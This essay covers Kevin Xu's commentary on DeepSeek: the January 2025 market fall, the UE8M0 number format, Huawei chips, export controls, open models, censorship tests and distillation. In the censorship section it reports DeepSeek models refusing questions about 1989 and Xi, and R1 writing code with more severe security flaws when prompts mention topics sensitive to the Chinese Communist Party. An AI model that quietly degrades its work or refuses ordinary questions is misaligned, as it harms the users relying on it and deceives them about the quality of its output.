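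By the end of 2025 the fund had moved toward hardware. Its five holdings included Nebius, Intel and Ciena, which makes networking equipment. According to Interconnected Capital's next annual letter, the fund roughly doubled between July and September 2025, mainly because of Nebius and Intel. Xu published his harshest judgment of the January panic in the middle of that quarter, when he had good reason to welcome continued spending on AI infrastructure. The same letter counts only one of his three investment themes for 2025 as correct.

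#### The "headfake"

In his Interconnected post *The Real DeepSeek Moment Just Arrived*, published on 25 August 2025, Xu called the January fall a "headfake", a sporting term for a feint that sends an opponent the wrong way. In his view, investors were right that Chinese labs were good at building models and that open models could compete at the frontier, but wrong that cheap training would ruin Nvidia and that heavy spending on AI infrastructure would stop.

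Xu's judgment on Nvidia has held up well. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January, a loss of nearly $600 billion, which implies that the company was worth about $3.5 trillion beforehand. On the day DeepSeek's V4 came out in April 2026, Nvidia closed at $5 trillion. Share prices can be too high or too low, but anyone who sold in the panic and stayed out missed a large gain.

DeepSeek's own behavior is better evidence about spending. It reportedly plans to build a huge cluster, even though its work supposedly made such clusters unnecessary. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), people familiar with the project expect the cluster to hold at least 160,000 accelerators, 78 times as many as V3's. The larger version of V4 has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report.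 By the same rule of thumb, that took about three times as much computation as V3. DeepSeek used its efficiency gains to train a bigger model on more text, as Patel and colleagues would have predicted.

Xu was also right about Chinese labs. His claim about open models needs qualifying, because they compete near the frontier but usually lag behind it, as V4 did.

So the panic was mostly a mistake about Nvidia and spending. Investors did have some reason to be nervous, because so much good news was already priced in. Xu made that point himself in February.

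### Was UE8M0 the real DeepSeek moment?

In his August post, Xu argues that the market panicked over the wrong event. On 21 August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1 and mentioned that it used a number format called UE8M0, then added in a comment that the format was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, rose 20 percent in a day, the most its exchange allows, and 11 percent the next. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* adds that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gained 14 percent and that more than 2,800 stocks rose.

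#### How the format works

UE8M0 is a format for the scaling factors that go with small groups of FP8 numbers. The name stands for "unsigned, eight exponent bits, no mantissa bits". The exponent of a floating-point number sets its size as a power of two, and the mantissa fills in the values between one power and the next. Without a mantissa, UE8M0 can represent only powers of two, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.

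Suppose the largest number in a group is 134.4. The version of FP8 that V3 uses can't go above 448, so the ideal scaling factor is 134.4 divided by 448, or 0.3. UE8M0 can't represent 0.3, so the software must choose 0.25 or 0.5. Dividing by 0.25 gives 537.6, which is too large to store. Dividing by 0.5 gives 268.8, which fits but leaves the top 40 percent of the range empty. This mainly affects the smallest numbers in the group, which are now more likely to round to zero.

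In return, the chip does less work. Multiplying by 0.3 takes a full multiplication, whereas multiplying by 0.5 only requires subtracting one from the exponent. The scaling factors also take up less memory, shrinking from 32 bits to eight. Geopolitechs says the format cuts the demand on memory bandwidth by 75 percent, but that is probably the saving on the scaling factors alone. A group of 128 FP8 numbers with its factor would go from 132 bytes to 129, a saving of about 2 percent.

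#### Xu's argument and the objections

Xu was most interested in whether software could set the direction for Chinese chip design. Chinese chipmakers had been trying to copy Nvidia's latest product without access to the best factories. If they designed chips for DeepSeek's models instead, they would have a clearer and easier target, and SMIC's older manufacturing processes might be good enough. Xu called this a "software-led" path and compared it to Linux and Android, operating systems that hardware makers adapted to. He thought it could eventually give China chips for large training runs, an area where it was then seriously weak. He suggested that the US market had overestimated DeepSeek in January and might now be underestimating it.

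He acknowledged that the loss of precision might be too great, and wrote that the bet "could fail spectacularly". He may have worried too much about precision, since only the scaling factors lose their mantissa and the numbers they scale remain ordinary FP8.

A stronger objection is that DeepSeek didn't invent the format and Chinese chips weren't the first to support it. Xu notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips already did, while Huawei's Ascend chips didn't yet support FP8. DeepSeek may therefore have been steering Chinese chipmakers toward a feature Nvidia already sold. A reply at the end of the Geopolitechs article similarly describes the comment as DeepSeek aligning itself with a general industry trend, with no hint of a breakthrough in Chinese manufacturing. If so, Chinese investors read too much into one sentence about V3.1, as US investors had with one number about V3 seven months earlier.

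### Which chips DeepSeek uses now

Xu's prediction depends on whether Chinese chips can both run and train DeepSeek's models. The chips now run the models, but there is much less evidence that they can train them.

There are conflicting signals about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which the US doesn't allow Nvidia to ship to China. The official thought the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia but, according to the report Arab News carried, wouldn't explain how the government knew. Virginia Business reported that the official also expected DeepSeek to say it had trained on Huawei's chips.

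When V4 appeared in April, Huawei promised "full support", as Gordon (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. DeepSeek made a narrower statement, that it had finished adapting V4 for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, which doesn't cover training, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026). DeepSeek's engineers also report testing a method for overlapping communication with computation on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, where it sped up ordinary inference by 50 to 73 percent. They released the Nvidia version of the code.

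Other teams have since done some training on Ascend. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the Shenzhen government said a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had adjusted all of V4 Pro's parameters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper on post-training V4 models with Ascend hardware, followed in July. This is real progress, but post-training can be a tiny part of the work, and for V3 it took less than 0.2 percent of the GPU hours. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, writes that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded at inference but still struggle with training.

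V5 will be a harder test for Chinese chips because DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei's Ascend chips to train it, whereas their role so far has been mainly inference. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) relays this from a Chinese press report that cites several industry sources. Training is likely to take place in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). If the plan works, Chinese chips will have taken about two years from Xu's post to reach the stage he hoped for.

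His claim about influence has held up better. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, reports that DeepSeek is helping to shape Huawei's future chips and that the two companies work together more closely than a supplier and customer normally would. The V4 technical report contains the kind of advice DeepSeek might be giving Huawei. In it, DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to support about 6.1 trillion operations per second on V4 Pro, and advises chipmakers to aim for that balance because faster links beyond it bring little benefit. As with UE8M0, DeepSeek also chose a number format partly for hardware that didn't exist yet. It stores V4's expert weights in a four-bit format that doesn't raise peak speed on existing chips but could make future ones up to a third more efficient.

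DeepSeek now runs inference on Huawei's Ascend chips as a commercial service. On 1 December 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, on the Ascend 950. DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives the company's figures for a two-hour period, in which the typical request received its first token in 277 milliseconds and each stream then produced about 138 tokens a second. Caching helped by letting the system reuse earlier work for most of the input. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds DeepSeek's estimate that each chip brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) of revenue an hour at off-peak prices. Shares linked to Huawei's computing business jumped again.

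## What did Xu think DeepSeek meant for the United States and China?

Politicians argued about whether DeepSeek had made the US export controls pointless, and Xu thought it hadn't. Days after Nvidia's shares fell, he told ChinaTalk that the controls had worked "reasonably well" and that Chinese labs would have gone much further without them. In his later posts, he wrote less about chips and more about the contest between open and closed models, which he thought mattered at least as much as the contest between the United States and China.

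### Had the export controls failed?

Xu's evidence that the controls were hurting DeepSeek was second-hand. Liang had met China's premier, Li Qiang, just before the Lunar New Year. According to the leak Xu found most reliable, Liang told Li that DeepSeek was short of chips and that the controls really hurt. A founder asking a premier for help has reason to stress the shortage, but DeepSeek's engineers would hardly have put so much work into V3's network traffic if they had owned better chips.

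Xu also accused the critics of confusing a tactic with a strategy. The strategy, "small yard, high fence", was to guard a few critical technologies closely, and export controls were one way to do it. A good Chinese model might mean that the tactic needed adjusting, but whether to keep holding Chinese AI back was a separate decision for the new president. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China for a 25 percent fee (Babic and Wong, 2026). The H200 is more powerful than the H800, which the US had banned two years earlier. In Xu's terms this was a change of strategy, and it is weak evidence of whether the tactic had worked.

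Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* made a more ambitious case for the controls in the week of the share fall. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he had a commercial interest in limiting a rival. Like Patel and colleagues, he thought V3 was roughly on trend, and he put it close to US models seven to ten months older. He expected AI smarter than nearly all humans to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would still need millions of chips. He argued that if China could get that many, it might put more of its AI to military use and take the lead. Otherwise, only the US and its allies would have such systems, and they might use them to build even better ones.

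Amodei cited as evidence the roughly 50,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly had. The H800s had probably shipped before the ban, the H20s were still legal, and smugglers must have supplied any H100s. He reasoned that without effective controls, all of the chips would have been H100s. This is a fair inference, though it relies on an outside estimate. Amodei's view also partly conflicts with Xu's. Amodei thought DeepSeek had nearly as many resources as US companies, so on his account the controls had barely slowed it so far and would matter mainly once clusters grew. Xu thought the controls had already held Chinese labs back.

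Amodei accepted that smugglers could hide $1 billion in chip sales but doubted that they could hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. Later cases fit this view. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing chip trafficking, cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, or 130,000 a year at the same rate. A yearly supply of that size would be plenty for one lab but is far short of millions. The Huawei cluster that DeepSeek reportedly plans, with at least 160,000 chips, is also far short of millions.

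Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, gave a simpler explanation for DeepSeek's success on 29 January 2025, telling senators, "They stole things, they broke in" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also complained that DeepSeek had found ways around the chip rules and relied on Meta's open models. In the testimony that ChinaTalk quotes, he gave no evidence of a break-in, and using models that Meta gives away isn't theft. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, also called DeepSeek "an export control failure", but they blamed the Commerce Department for closing the H800 loophole too late. If the loophole was open when DeepSeek bought its H800s, the purchase was legal.

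A year later, the House Select Committee on China (2026) repeated the charge of theft in a letter to Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, and alleged that DeepSeek ran on restricted chips. The committee's new documents instead concerned technical help that Nvidia had given DeepSeek. The committee conceded that no public information at the time had identified DeepSeek as a military contractor.

Ritwik Gupta thought the controls were failing for a different reason. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined how Tencent powered its Hunyuan-Large model with H20s, which the US allowed at the time. They argued that better software, such as lower-precision arithmetic, was making up for weaker chips. In the article that ChinaTalk published alongside Xu's post, Gupta wrote that such gains "effectively nullify" controls on hardware and that V3 seemed to confirm this. He wanted Washington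 to define which computing tasks it meant to prevent, then keep testing which chips could do them.

Unlike Lutnick, Gupta had real examples. They show that a lab can build a good model on permitted chips, but the lab may still be worse off for using them. US labs can run the same software on better hardware, and some advances help them more. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, innovations such as the Transformer, the design behind most language models, bring larger gains to labs with more computing power. Even a Chinese engineer whose rebuttal of Amodei appears in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* granted that the controls might delay some breakthroughs. The evidence best fits Xu's modest claim that the controls slow Chinese labs without stopping them, although he never estimated by how much.

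### Open against closed

Xu put his larger claim in the subtitle of *DeepSeek Diffusion* on 7 February 2025, after giving much of the reasoning in the ChinaTalk interview. He said that open source has no borders and that the engineers at its conferences sort themselves by programming language more than by nationality. Most businesses want affordable AI for jobs such as summarizing customer calls. They could run a Chinese model on a cloud they trusted, and Microsoft had already added DeepSeek to its own. Cheap open models therefore threatened the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic could charge, whichever country the models came from. Xu admitted that national pride was also involved, because many Chinese engineers were tired of hearing that their work was copied and wanted Western companies to use it.

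In June 2025, Xu tried to explain why the best open models were Chinese. He drew on Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, and Interconnected lists three advantages:

- **Expertise.** China produces 47 percent of the world's top AI talent, counted by where researchers took their first degree. Its factories and biotech companies also have specialists who can judge whether a model's answer is right. Labs need such people for reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good results.
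- **Data.** Chinese industry generates large amounts of useful data. Chinese labs also had the Chinese internet largely to themselves, because OpenAI and most of its US rivals had stayed out of the market. (Xu later withdrew the claim of a general data advantage.)
- **Open research.** Academics share their work by default, and Chinese universities push them toward industry. Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, requires researchers to spend time at companies it has invested in if they want promotion.

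Stoica added that labs avoid repeating one another's work when they share code and weights, while the leading US labs all build much the same thing in secret.

The academic habit probably explains less than Xu suggests, because US academics share their work too. His post also gives a plainer explanation, which is that Chinese labs were behind, and giving technology away is a proven way to catch up and weaken the leader. Moonshot's history supports this. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* (July 2026), the company's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, so it opened the later ones. In *Chinese Open Source*, a history Interconnected published in March 2026, Xu gives more weight to commercial motives. The Chinese economy was growing slowly, and open source let foreign customers who distrusted Chinese products try the technology for free. He also points out that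 the government took little interest in open source until 2021, which weakens the theory that Beijing planned to flood the world with free models.

Labs that open their models for commercial reasons can also restrict them for the same kind of reason. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it required any company with revenue above $20 million a year to sign an agreement before selling access to the model. Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the change was necessary for survival, because labs that give their models away subsidize direct competitors.

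Moonshot's license also makes it harder to separate the two contests. Courts might treat a plain download of weights as information, which the US government has little power to block, but a contract with Moonshot is clearly business with a Chinese company, which the government can forbid. Officials do seem to care more about nationality than openness, so Xu's thesis describes the market better than the politics. Xu and Lambert warned in June 2026 against a ban on open models, but according to *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that summer, nobody in Washington was pushing for one. Officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which happen to be open.

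### Did R1 lead to gpt-oss?

Xu's favorite example of open models changing a US company is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In Interconnected, he argued that OpenAI would not have released it the way it did without DeepSeek's example. Both companies chose licenses that let people do almost anything with the model, and released models that show their full chain of reasoning. OpenAI also released its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model, much as DeepSeek had released some of its tools.

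The timing supports Xu. About six months earlier, soon after the DeepSeek moment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on "the wrong side of history" by keeping its models closed. Meta had been giving away Llama for two years, but that had not led OpenAI to do the same. Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted* says R1 also alarmed Meta, which reportedly rushed to add reasoning to its next Llama.

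The similarities between the two releases are weaker evidence. Alibaba's Qwen models already used the same license as gpt-oss, and by Xu's later account Alibaba was releasing open weights before DeepSeek was. Xu also gives a separate reason for making the reasoning visible: people want to check each step when an AI agent carries out a long task by itself. R1 probably helped persuade OpenAI to release an open model, but it didn't necessarily determine the form of the release.

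### Does the censorship happen in the cloud?

Xu's argument depends partly on whether Western companies can use Chinese models without Chinese censorship. His January 2025 test was a response to Mark Zuckerberg, who had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that DeepSeek's model would not criticize Xi Jinping and would deny that Tiananmen Square happened. Xu asked whether any politically significant event took place in China in 1989, and whether Xi is a good president. He tested Alibaba's Qwen as well as DeepSeek, and Interconnected gives these results:

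| Setting | DeepSeek on 1989 | DeepSeek on Xi | Qwen on 1989 | Qwen on Xi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's laptop | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Developer's own website | Refused | Refused | Answered | Error message |
| Nebius | Refused | Answered in Chinese, like a state news agency | Answered | Answered |

Xu also ran Llama 3.3 on the laptop for comparison, and its answers had much the same substance.

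The Qwen results support his conclusion that the censorship happens in the cloud, because only Alibaba's own website failed to answer. But Qwen also answered freely on Nebius, so a filter there probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's refusal. More likely, DeepSeek had trained the model to refuse, even though the older V2 answered on the laptop. Xu ran the whole test in under an hour and got only twelve answers, and a model can answer the same question differently the next time. His fund also held Nebius shares.

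Later research also suggests that some of the problem is in the model itself. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*. A website filter can block an answer, but it is unlikely to make code less secure. Xu told ChinaTalk that few business users would ask about Tiananmen. But many of them use these models to write code, so CrowdStrike's finding should concern them more than a refusal to discuss Tiananmen.

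### From "race" to "co-opetition"

In November 2025, Xu decided to stop calling the US-China contest in AI a "race". He wrote in Interconnected's *From Race to Co-opetition* that his use of the word had been lazy, because it implies a finish line and a single winner. In an interview recorded that December, AI Proem's *Sovereign AI, Open Source, and the Gulf's Big Bet*, he said that even firm believers in AGI don't expect progress to end once somebody builds it.

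He replaced it with "co-opetition", an existing business term, which he divided into three parts. Labs compete fiercely, both between the two countries and within each. Researchers still cooperate, and Americans and Chinese jointly produced 12 percent of the AI papers in one study covering 2022 to 2024. Companies also "co-opt" each other's work, often without credit. Chinese startups built on Llama in the first years of the AI boom, and Airbnb, Cursor and UiPath now use Chinese models. Deep Cogito, a US startup, built a model on DeepSeek V3 and boasted that it was the best open-weight model from an American company.

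Within weeks, Xu was again describing the contest in terms of winners, comparing it to a football game and giving the halftime score.

He concedes that talk of a race can motivate a country to do big things. Amodei's essay offers a better reason to keep the word "race". If AI systems can help build their successors, a lead of a few months might grow into a lasting one, and timing would matter a lot even without a finish line. Xu dismissed this idea in June 2026 with "recursive self-improvement be damned". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* answers it more fully, arguing that rivals would copy advanced AI just as they ended the US nuclear monopoly after four years. The gap between the two countries has narrowed since 2025, which supports Xu's view so far. But Amodei was writing about more powerful systems, and a growing lead might look small at first.

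### Distillation and the charge of theft

Xu regards co-opting as normal in open source, but US labs call one form of it, distillation, theft. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese labs of distillation in February 2026, and in April the White House alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Anthropic said the three labs it accused had used fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

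US companies distill one another's models too. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly". Lambert quotes the exchange in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* and argues that how Chinese labs get access to the models is a bigger problem than the distillation itself. The White House makes a similar distinction. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models, according to LawAI.

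It is harder to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert writes that the benefits vary widely from one skill to another. Xu has suggested in Interconnected that a country trying to stay ahead might let some distillation continue, because a student model can't surpass its teacher, though he added that the engineers who train the student can learn and go further by themselves. Western labs now learn from Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines Lab, which used synthetic data in developing its Inkling model.

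### The gap in late 2026

The US lead in released models has shrunk to a few months. Asia Society puts it at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and DeepSeek estimated three to six months for V4. These figures can understate the lead, because US labs restrict access to some of their strongest models. In the summer of 2026, participants in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion still saw open-weight models that match Anthropic's Mythos as a future risk.

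DeepSeek is now one of several strong Chinese labs. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks in July and pushed the debate in Washington "into overdrive", according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Developers who want to adapt an open model now usually start with Qwen, whose share of new adaptations rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, according to Sequoia. DeepSeek still competes very strongly on price. Shao and Graylin (2026) report in *Has the AI race shifted* that V4 Flash, its smaller model, scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on an independent index and cost 60 percent less per task.

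Low prices have won Chinese labs many users. By July, Chinese open-weight models held the top six places and seven of the top ten on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*. The ranking probably overstates their share of the whole market, because many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The venture capital firm Sequoia believes most US AI startups use Chinese weights somewhere in their products.

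The Trump administration wants US companies to drop these Chinese models. Sources told Axios for *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that officials were relying more on procurement rules, threats of trade blacklisting and public pressure than on an outright ban. The companies have few powerful US open models to switch to, and the Chinese ones are cheaper.
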